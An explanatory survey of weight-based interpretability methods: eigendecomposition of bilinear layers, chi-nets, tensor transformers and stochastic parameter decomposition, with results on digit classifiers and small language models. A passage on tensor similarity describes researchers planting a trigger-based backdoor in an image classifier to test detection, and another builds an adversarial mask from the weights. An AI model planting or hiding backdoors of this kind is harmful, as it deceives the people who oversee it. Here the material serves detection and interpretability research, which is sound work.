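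The interaction matrix also removes the sign and scale ambiguity of decoded word lists. Flipping or rescaling a neuron's up-projection row and writing vector together changes $w_a$ and $c_a$ in ways that cancel, so $Q$ stays the same.

### From the interaction matrix to eigenvectors

Since $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, only the sum $Q_{ij} + Q_{ji}$ affects the output. We can therefore replace both entries by their average, which makes $Q$ symmetric. This removes the antisymmetric part of $Q$, a matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$, which does not affect the output. The number $x^\top A x$ equals its own transpose, $x^\top A^\top x = -x^\top A x$, so it must be zero.

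Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length one, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Written in terms of them, the output is

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each term projects the input onto one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by a constant. There are no cross terms, so each direction's contribution can be studied separately. Pearce and colleagues treat each eigenvector as a candidate feature and its term as that feature's activation. Because the projection is squared, the sign of $\lambda_i$ determines whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and the sign of $q_i$ has no effect.

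The smallest interesting case is a single neuron with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, which outputs $x_1 x_2$. Its interaction matrix and the symmetric version are

$$w v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric matrix has eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $-\tfrac12$ along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so

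$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2}{2} - \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{2}.$$

At $x = (3, 1)$ the two terms are 4 and −1, which add up to the correct output, 3. At $x = (3, 0)$ they are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel. Like an AND gate, the output is nonzero only when both inputs are nonzero, and the eigenvectors express this as a pair of terms with opposite signs. The same pair appears in a language model discussed later.

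A layer of this form gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, since both give the same squares. Biases fix this, because $(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c)$ expands to the original quadratic part plus a linear part and a constant. Appending a fixed 1 to the input lets one interaction matrix represent all three. Most models in the experiments have no biases, because leaving them out did not hurt performance.

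"Exact" applies to one layer and its immediate input. The eigenvectors do not cover what attention or earlier layers did to produce that input.

### Three ways to start

To get an interaction matrix, one first needs an output direction. What a researcher can do depends on which features are already known.

If features are known on both sides of the layer, for example from one SAE trained on its inputs and another on its outputs, the bilinear tensor can be rewritten in terms of them. For output feature $a$ and input features $b$ and $c$, the rewritten tensor has one number $\tilde b_{abc}$, and the output feature's activation is

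$$z_a^{\text{out}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{b,c} \tilde b_{abc}\, z_b^{\text{in}} z_c^{\text{in}}\Big),$$

apart from whatever part of the input the SAE fails to reconstruct. The table of interactions is huge, but only pairs of active input features count. With 30 active features, the setting in the language experiments, there are 465 pairs for each output feature, counting each feature's pairing with itself.

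When only the output features are known, such as the rows of the unembedding in a shallow model, the eigendecomposition finds the input directions that drive each one.

When no features are available, Pearce and colleagues flatten the tensor into an ordinary matrix by combining its two input sides, then apply a singular value decomposition. This is a simple form of higher-order SVD. It ranks output directions by how much of the tensor they account for and gives each one an interaction matrix, which can be split into eigenvectors as before. In a digit classifier, the top output direction roughly separates digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one (mainly 5). The next direction sorts digits by the slant of the top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these much easier to interpret than the eigenvectors for individual digits, but they expect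 the method to become more useful, and to take more computation, with more output classes.

### Digits and clothes

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers with an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an unembedding. Pearce and colleagues trained these classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They computed the eigenvectors for each class and used the embedding weights to turn each eigenvector into an image.

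For MNIST, the top positive eigenvector of a class usually looks like the whole digit or a characteristic curve in it. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two detect the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors are mostly edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs. Because the overlap between eigenvector and image is squared, an eigenvector with a bright stripe beside a dark one gives a large value if the image covers either stripe alone, but close to zero if it covers both, so it responds to edges and not to filled areas.

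Few of the eigenvalues are large. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the workshop paper that preceded this work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The later paper reports that a handful of eigenvectors is enough to keep the drop in accuracy to about 0.01%.

The top eigenvectors are also reproducible. They have cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs that start from different random weights, depending on the size of the model. They match less closely between models of different sizes. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg compared a model 300 dimensions wide with one 30 dimensions wide and found similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 for the top eigenvectors, although some of these pairs still looked alike.

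Individual predictions can be broken down in the same way. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model still classified it correctly, because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 6 and 8 much more than 5. But it misclassified a 2 with a flat top and a steep stroke as a 7, because the eigenvectors for 2 respond to a curved top and a bottom line, which this digit only partly had.

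### Overfitting that test images rarely show

Without regularisation, the top eigenvectors concentrate on a few pixels near the edge of the image, which digits almost never reach. This is overfitting to a few unusual training images. It is obvious in the weights but would be hard to find from activations on ordinary digits, because those pixels are nearly always blank.

Adding random noise to the training images removed the artefacts and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In the workshop experiments, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg added noise before every layer, and validation accuracy rose from 98.05% to 98.34%. Dropout, another common regulariser, had little effect on the features. Shifting or rotating the training images spread the overfitting out but did not stop it.

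The later paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. According to the main text, more noise gives a spectrum with fewer large eigenvalues, but the measurements in the appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. The measurements are more credible, since the main text cites that same appendix for its claim.

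Pearce and colleagues then used the eigenvectors to attack the classifier with a mask, a faint pattern meant to make the model classify any image as a 3. Adding an eigenvector for 3 would also set off eigenvectors for other digits, because they overlap. For example, if two eigenvectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, adding $(1, 0)$ also gives a reading of 0.6 on the second. Adding $(1, -0.75)$ instead gives a reading of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The pseudoinverse, a matrix operation, finds such patterns for the top ten eigenvectors at once, and the resulting mask no longer looks like a 3.

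The mask lowered accuracy and raised the share of images classified as 3 by more than a shuffled version of the same mask did, even in a model trained with noise. In the model without regularisation, this also worked with a mask that changed only pixels at the outer edge of the picture, which were lit in fewer than 1% of images. Finding these masks required no training and no runs of the model. The experiment is the best evidence that the eigenvectors have a causal role, because the researchers predicted the effect from the weights and then saw it in the outputs.

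### A puzzle with a known answer

One way to check that an eigenvector shows the computation, and not just a plausible picture, is to use a network whose rule is known. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper challenged others to work out the rule he had trained an image classifier on MNIST to follow. The classifier was meant to answer "True" when the picture was similar to one particular image of a 1, or to that image with black and white reversed, and "False" otherwise. Two researchers worked out the rule using several methods, access to the data and a hint about what to look for.

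Pearce and colleagues could not analyse Casper's network because it is not bilinear, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "True" and "False" outputs. One positive eigenvalue dominated. The positive part of its eigenvector matched the target image, and the negative part matched the reverse of that image. Two minor eigenvectors sharpened the decision boundary for the training images and disappeared with more regularisation. This model did need biases, because it had to learn a similarity threshold.

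The result shows that the decomposition can recover a rule from weights alone, but the test was favourable. The rule, "similar to this image or to its reverse", almost defines a large squared dot product, so a single eigenvector could encode all of it. The researchers also knew the answer beforehand, unlike the people who solved the original.

### Language models

In a one-layer language model, the unembedding can still supply the output directions. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained such a model, with attention and a bilinear MLP, on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They then looked for what drives the prediction of "swim". When they used the unembedding row for "swim" directly, they mostly found grammar that suits any verb, such as "love to", so they subtracted the average row of nine other verbs.

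Most of the remaining eigenvectors were easy to label from the texts that activated them most strongly. One positive eigenvector responds to aquatic animals as subjects. A negative one responds to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The largest positive eigenvector responds both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, which fits "swim" as the start of "swimsuit". A strong negative eigenvector lowers the prediction of "swim" when the context already contains many swimming words. The researchers suspect that it cancels a cruder prediction that attention has already added.

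We can read some of what the model has learned directly from the interaction matrices, without eigenvectors. For example, they show which pairs of earlier and current tokens predict a quotation mark. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 strongest pairs were a verb of speech, such as "said" or "shouted", followed by a comma or a colon.

In deeper models, the unembedding is a poor guide to what the middle layers write, so Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs. Their main example is a circuit in a six-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters. Two output features in one layer write in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.975. Both are active on "not", "never" and "wasn't", but one promotes words like "good" and "safe" and the other words like "bad" and "hurt".

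The interaction matrix shows how the layer computes the feature that promotes "good". Input features for negation have strong positive interactions with input features that promote negative words, while features of the same kind interact little with each other. So if the model was going to predict "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer promotes "good" instead. The matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, as they are for the product $x_1 x_2$, with sentiment and negation in the roles of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sentiment or negation alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the positive and negative terms largely cancel.

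Those two eigenvectors approximate the feature well but not perfectly. Their combined value has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 counting only inputs where the feature is active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

To see whether it was typical, they approximated many SAE features by their top eigenvectors in the TinyStories model and in two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two, most features had correlations above 0.75. That is remarkably few eigenvectors for a matrix with hundreds of them, but a correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. The figures also cover only inputs on which the feature is active, so we can infer little from them about how often the approximation would falsely detect a feature. The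 researchers note that correlations are generally lower on inactive features, where noise dominates.

Another reason for caution, given in an appendix, is that how well the weights explain a feature depends heavily on how the feature was found. For one layer of the largest model, the researchers trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before. The reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59 and was still rising. These SAEs are nearly interchangeable by the usual measures, but the layer looks far simpler with some of them than with others.

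### Where eigenvectors can mislead

The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix can differ from the network's features, because eigenvectors are always perpendicular and features need not be. Suppose a layer computes $(f_1 \cdot x)^2 + (f_2 \cdot x)^2$ with $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The eigenvectors are the normalised sum and difference of $f_1$ and $f_2$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The decomposition reproduces the output exactly, but neither eigenvector matches $f_1$ or $f_2$.

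Superposition makes this worse. Suppose the layer sums the squared readings of the three features at 120 degrees from the toy example in the first section. The interaction matrix is then 1.5 times the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The three original directions could be recovered only from the data, in which the features appear one at a time.

Pearce and colleagues expect orthogonality to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor itself, which would allow overlapping directions. They also warn that an eigenvector can be polysemantic. In the workshop model, the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector for the digit 1 show strokes at different slants. Because the eigenvector's activation is squared, the two parts can serve separate patterns as long as those patterns don't occur together.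 The problem is likely to be more serious in text, which has many patterns that rarely occur together.

The size of an eigenvalue can also be misleading. A term with $\lambda = 10$ and a typical reading of 0.1 contributes $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$, while a term with $\lambda = 1$ and a typical reading of 1 contributes 1, ten times as much. This problem arises with the overfitted edge pixels, which dominate the top eigenvectors of unregularised models but are blank in nearly every image. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg therefore also ranked eigenvectors by their average activation on data. In their regularised digit models the two rankings mostly agreed, and the most active eigenvector often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

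Even then, an eigenvector's activity doesn't determine its effect on the final answer. The three images that most activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. A negative eigenvector that detects a horizontal line in the middle of the image probably cancels out this activation.

### What it costs to drop the nonlinear function

These analyses require a bilinear model, which *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls an unconventional design choice. That paper approximates ordinary MLPs with polynomials instead. Few people would train bilinear models if they performed much worse than ordinary ones.

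Bilinear layers performed almost as well as other gated MLPs when Pearce and colleagues compared them in six-layer TinyStories models. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with a ReLU gate and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the usual SiLU-gated MLP. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. However, bilinear layers are slightly faster to compute, and with equal training time the loss was 1.337 for both the bilinear and ReLU-gated models and 1.336 for SwiGLU. The difference therefore matters mainly when data are scarce.

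Fine-tuning can also convert an existing model's SwiGLU layers into bilinear ones. SwiGLU layers use the SiLU function, which is $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the function becomes $z/2$, which is linear, so gradually lowering $\beta$ to zero makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, lowering $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens and then training for another 280 million. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned on the same data without conversion.

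In the workshop paper, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that the gap narrows with more fine-tuning. The bilinear version of TinyLlama had a validation loss of 2.450 after 105 million tokens and 2.354 after 500 million, while an unconverted copy had levelled off at 2.294 after 105 million. TinyLlama was originally trained on three trillion tokens, so even the longer conversion used only about 0.02% as many.

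Conversion produces a different network with similar performance. The workshop paper warns that conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and recommends using the bilinear version as well as studying it. An analysis of the converted TinyLlama would not reliably describe the original.

Another compromise is to keep a nonlinear activation function but choose one that interferes less with the analysis. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes one designed to keep the eigenvalue structure of a bilinear layer.

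### Several layers at once

The simplest way to analyse two bilinear layers is to apply the decomposition twice, using each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this for a two-layer digit classifier. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. Traced back to pixels, the positive term depends on sharp strokes specific to the digit, and the negative term on vague shapes that resemble it. They hypothesise that the negative term helps the classifier reject inputs that only roughly resemble the digit. A scrawl that looks vaguely like a 6, for example, would activate the negative term without activating the positive one enough to offset it.

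The approach does not scale. In a model 300 dimensions wide, one output direction leads to 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer before it and 27 million in the one before that.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this explosion by looking for a single set of directions in each hidden layer that works well for all outputs. They call their stacks of bilinear layers χ-nets. Each layer is quadratic in its input, so a stack of $L$ layers computes a polynomial of degree up to $2^L$, and a constant input lets it include lower-degree terms too.

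Analysing each layer's weights on its own would miss something. Suppose the first layer writes two directions equally strongly, but the second layer reads only one of them. The first layer's weights give no hint that the other is useless. The χ-net algorithm takes later layers into account in three steps:

1. Going from input to output, it rewrites each layer's tensor in a standard orthonormal form and passes the leftover scaling on to the next layer. The function the network computes stays the same.
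2. Going back from output to input, it calculates for each hidden layer how strongly every direction affects the final output through all the layers above, and takes the eigenvectors of the result.
3. It removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

The last step can change the network's overall tensor only by a guaranteed limited amount, but there is no such guarantee yet for the loss. Computing time grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of the width. Memory grows with the third power of the width, and Dooms and colleagues name it as the main bottleneck for wide models.

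They tested the algorithm on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In a three-layer model 256 dimensions wide, they could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Analysing the layers one at a time did not reveal this. By a measure of how many dimensions contain most of the weight, ordinary SVD gave between 83 and 229 per layer, while the new algorithm gave between 2 and 13.

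The simplified model turned out to be nearly linear at the bottom. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight was on interactions with the constant input, which amount to plain sums. This made it possible to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to pixels, where they look like typical digits. The χ-nets were also almost as accurate as ReLU networks:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
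| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The table also shows that this was an easy test of depth. A purely linear model gets only 23%, one bilinear layer provides nearly all the improvement over that, and two more add just 1.6 percentage points. An algorithm that finds near-linear early layers in this model may find something far messier in a network whose accuracy depends on its depth, as Dooms and colleagues expect for deeper models.

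### Transformers without softmax

Bilinear MLPs on their own do not make a transformer language model analysable from end to end, because the softmax in attention is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention removes the softmax. Each head instead has two sets of query and key matrices, computes two attention scores for every pair of tokens and multiplies them. A transformer with both bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs is almost entirely a polynomial, and researchers call it a tensor transformer.

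In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use this to compare whole networks through their weights. Comparing weights directly fails even for the neuron that computes $x_1 x_2$. Swapping $w$ and $v$ leaves the output unchanged but moves the single non-zero entry of $wv^\top$ to the opposite corner, so the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0. After both are made symmetric, the similarity is 1. The same idea extends to polynomials of any degree. The resulting measure, tensor similarity, equals 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. An algorithm computes it layer by layer without writing out the full tensor, which would be enormous.

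In one test, the researchers planted a backdoor in a house-number classifier. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images, relabelled those images as 9, and continued training. The classifier's behaviour on clean images showed little sign of the backdoor, and existing similarity measures did not detect the change. Tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. Because the method works from weights, nobody had to guess the trigger. But it needs a copy of the model from before the backdoor was added for comparison, and it shows which output changed but not what triggers the backdoor.

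The measure corresponds to comparing the two networks on random inputs from a standard normal distribution, where every direction is equally common. Real images and texts are distributed very differently, so two networks could differ a lot by this measure but hardly at all in use. However, treating all directions equally also lets the measure catch behaviour that ordinary data would not trigger.

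*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, by Riggs, partly answers whether such transformers perform well enough. Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU MLPs and bilinear or softmax attention. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches to reach the same loss. It also had about 10% more parameters, and the 4% figure assumes that both kinds of attention take equally long per step, although softmax ran much faster with its optimised code. In earlier runs with smaller models, the tensor variants did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax. Riggs puts the true difference somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better. The models are not quite pure polynomials, because they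 normalise their queries and keys.

Little work has been done on interpreting these models. A polynomial that describes a whole transformer exactly can still be far too large to read, and Riggs acknowledged in the comments on the post that expanding one into separate terms would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only three substantive works on interpretability. One is the bilinear MLP work, and another, TensorLens, rewrites an ordinary transformer as a single tensor that has to be recomputed for each input. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines a good explanation as the shortest one that stays faithful to the model, and suggests using tensor networks to measure both length and faithfulness. It contains no experiments on language models. The negation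 circuit, which sits in a single layer and relies on SAE features, is still the most detailed mechanism found in a bilinear language model. Riggs has since begun looking for circuits in tensor networks, and estimates that four or five people work on the approach full-time.

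## Splitting a whole network's parameters into components

Bilinear analysis requires a network built for the purpose, but linear parameter decomposition works on an ordinary trained network with ReLUs or other nonlinear functions. It splits all of the network's weight matrices together. The drawback of this generality is that the method has to find the split by gradient descent while running the network on data, and the result is approximate.

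Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the idea and the first method. They write all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and look for vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it:

$$\theta^* = \sum_c P_c$$

Suppose a language model has one mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism may use many neurons in several layers, but it is still a single vector in the space of all weights. Changing the weights along this vector would change the model's output on a text about the colour of the sky, but subtracting the vector from the weights should not affect the output on a text about tax law.

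Many sets of vectors sum to $\theta^*$, so Braun and colleagues impose two more conditions. The network should need as few components as possible on any input (minimality), and each component should involve few layers and have low rank (simplicity). Splitting the weights by neuron gives components that sum exactly to $\theta^*$, but it is a poor decomposition because a typical input uses many neurons and each neuron serves several functions.

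Braun and colleagues call a component that meets all the conditions a mechanism of the network. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Under this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

### How much to merge

Minimality and simplicity can conflict, since merging two components gives a shorter list of more complicated parts. Braun and colleagues settle the conflict by counting the bits needed to describe what the network uses on an input $x$:

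$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha\, \mathrm{rank}(P_c)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of components, so $\log_2 C$ bits identify one of them. The rank is summed over all layers, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits used for each rank-one piece.

With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, an active rank-one component takes 18 bits. Two active rank-one components take 36 bits, while a single rank-two component that combines them takes 26. The merged component also takes 26 bits on inputs that need only one of the two pieces, where a separate piece would take 18. Merging therefore saves bits overall only if both pieces are needed on more than 44% of the inputs that need either.

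That threshold depends on $\alpha$, which the researcher chooses. As $\alpha$ grows, every component stays at rank one, and at $\alpha = 0$ the whole network merges into one component. So even in theory, the number of mechanisms depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$.

### The first method and its faults

Ranks and counts have no useful gradients, so *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (APD), the method in the paper, trains the components on a substitute. For each input it estimates how much every component matters, adds up the $k$ components with the highest estimates, and runs the network again with only those. Training minimises

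$$\Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x|\theta^*),\ f\big(x|\textstyle\sum_{c \in \text{top-}k} P_c\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_{c \in \text{top-}k}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

The first term makes the components add up to the weights. The second makes the selected components reproduce the network's output, with $D$ measuring the difference between two outputs. The third pushes singular values towards zero, which lowers the rank of the components, because a matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values. Here $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in layer $l$, and $p$ is below 1.

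Memory is the most obvious problem. Every component is as large as the network, so the 200 components that Braun and colleagues used for one toy network took 200 times as much memory as the network itself. If the number of components had to grow in proportion to the number of weights, memory use would grow with the square of the number of weights.

The method also requires choosing in advance how many components an input should use. One toy network had 100 input features, each active 1% of the time, which suggests an average of one component per input. With that average, batches with more active features than available components pushed some components to handle two features each. Raising the average to 1.28 reduced this, but most batches then had more components available than active features, and the method spread some features over several components. In a realistic network, nobody would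 know the right number even roughly.

APD's estimates of importance are also unreliable because they come from gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes in the weights, while removing a component is a large change. Suppose a component gives one token an attention score of 10 and the only other token has a score of 0. After the softmax, the first token gets 99.995% of the attention, but it would get 50% without the component. The softmax is almost flat at a score of 10, so the gradient predicts a change of only about 0.05 percentage points, and APD would assign the component a low importance.

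*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes gradients directly. Its method, L3D, pairs each input with a random other input and computes how the difference between the two outputs would respond to a small change in each weight. It then learns low-rank directions in weight space, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct any of these gradients. In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the five learned directions matched the features almost perfectly, and moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for one feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference between features that are active together. The directions show which weight changes affect the network's output, but they do not have to add up to its weights, and the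 sign of each direction is arbitrary.

### Rank-one pieces and causal importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced APD with a method (SPD) that avoids all three faults. It splits each weight matrix $W^l$ into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\, V_c^{l\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads along $V_c^l$ and writes along $U_c^l$. For a matrix with 50 rows and 1,000 columns, storing a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which superposition requires. Since every subcomponent already has rank one, the method does not need the penalty on singular values. Mechanisms that have a higher rank or span several layers have to be assembled afterwards from subcomponents that are active together.

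SPD also replaces the fixed number $k$ with a causal importance $g_c^l(x)$ for each subcomponent and input. This is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the minimum fraction of the subcomponent that must be kept. At 0 the subcomponent can be ablated freely, at 1 it must stay whole, and at 0.95 it can shrink by up to 5% without significantly affecting the output.

Measuring these numbers directly would take too many runs of the network, so a small MLP for each subcomponent learns to predict them. Its only input is $V_c^l \cdot a^l(x)$, which measures how strongly the subcomponent's reading direction is present in $a^l(x)$, the vector that the matrix receives. The MLP has 16 hidden neurons in most experiments. Its output passes through a "hard sigmoid", which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and sets lower numbers to 0 and higher numbers to 1.

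### Why every combination of ablations must be safe

To test the predicted importances, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_c^l = g_c^l(x) + \big(1 - g_c^l(x)\big)\, r_c^l, \qquad r_c^l \in [0, 1]$$

The mask lies between $g_c^l(x)$ and 1. The importances are acceptable only if the network's output stays about the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c^l$, not just when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed completely.

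This matters when two subcomponents cancel. Suppose that on some input one adds 1 to the output and the other subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unimportant if they were only removed together. But with masks of 0.8 and 0.3, the output is off by $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, so both count as important.

Without this rule, a decomposition could meet the other requirements without reflecting how the network works. Braun and colleagues describe a set of components that each perform one of the network's tasks but have nothing to do with how the network performs it. A final "filler" component equals the original weights minus all these task components. The full set then sums to $\theta^*$, and a single task component is enough for any input. This works only if the filler and the unused task components are removed together, because they cancel. Removing half of the filler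 and none of the task components would reveal the problem. Braun and colleagues already included this stricter condition in their definition of a decomposition, but APD could only estimate whether it held.

Checking every combination is impossible, so SPD draws each $r_c^l$ at random from 0 to 1 at every training step. The first loss compares the masked network with the original one, where $W'(x,r)$ stands for the masked matrices:

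$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = D\big(f(x|W'(x,r)),\ f(x|W)\big)$$

Masking everything at once makes this loss noisy. A second version therefore masks only one of the $L$ matrices at a time and averages the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D\big(f(x|W^1, \dots, W'^l(x,r), \dots, W^L),\ f(x|W)\big)$$

Both losses would be perfectly satisfied if every importance were 1, since then nothing would ever be ablated. A third loss pushes the importances down:

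$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p$$

The last loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, which is parameter faithfulness. $N$ is the number of weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\| W^l - \sum_c U_c^l V_c^{l\top}\Big\|^2$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the four. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random set of masks per step was enough.

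The cancelling pair shows how the losses trade off. If both subcomponents have importance $g$, each mask is uniformly distributed between $g$ and 1, and the average squared error is $(1-g)^2/6$. If $p = 1$ and the importance loss has coefficient $\beta$, the total loss is $(1-g)^2/6 + 2\beta g$, which is smallest at $g = 1 - 6\beta$. With $\beta = 0.003$, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest network, the importance is 0.98, so a moderate error in the coefficient does little harm. But once $\beta$ reaches $1/6$, the importance drops to zero even though both subcomponents matter.

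The losses penalise importances, not the size of the weights, so they don't push subcomponents to shrink. For the same reason, setting $p = 2$ doesn't encourage subcomponents to split. In an SAE, a squared penalty would reward splitting one feature of strength 1 into two of strength ½, since the penalty would fall from 1 to ½. In SPD, both halves of a needed subcomponent would still have an importance of about 1, so splitting it would double the penalty.

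### Redundant mechanisms

Removing a single subcomponent may leave the output unchanged even if its causal importance is high. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that other parts of the network may compensate for the loss.

For example, suppose two subcomponents each contribute 1 to a sum, and the output is the sum capped at 1. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both reduces the output to 0. To keep the output at 1, their masks must add up to at least 1. Importances of 1 and 0 guarantee this, as do 0 and 1, or ½ and ½. With $p = 1$, the penalty is the same for all three pairs. With $p = 2$, it is ½ for ½ and ½, and 1 for the other two, so the method favors ½ and ½. So when a network does the same thing twice, the importances depend on the form of the penalty as well as on the network.

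### Features in superposition

The first test network compresses its input into fewer dimensions and reconstructs it:

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The inputs are sparse, with each feature active 5% of the time. One version has five features and a two-dimensional hidden layer, where the columns of $W$ form a regular pentagon. The other has 40 features and ten hidden dimensions.

The natural mechanisms are the columns of $W$, one for each feature. For example, the network from the first section holds three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another, and its matrix has the columns $f_1 = (1,0)$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. When only the first feature is active, the other two columns are multiplied by zero, so ablating them changes nothing. Each single-feature input therefore needs only one subcomponent. If we split the matrix by rows instead, $f_1$ needs only the first row,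 but $f_2$ and $f_3$ need both, so the average is 1.67 subcomponents per input.

In decoding, ablation is safe for a different reason. When only the first feature is present, the ReLU turns the negative readings for the other two into zero anyway, so ablating their subcomponents of $W^\top$ doesn't change the output.

Singular value decomposition could not recover the columns because it finds at most as many pieces as the rank of the matrix, which is two here. SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the five-feature network. Five of them learned one column each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The table compares both methods with the true columns. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, and the size ratio is the learned column's length divided by the true column's length.

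| Network | APD: cosine similarity | APD: size ratio | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD finds the right directions but makes the columns about 10% too short in the small network, where it needed a special adjustment to work at all. SPD nearly eliminates the shrinkage and gives the same result with different random seeds.

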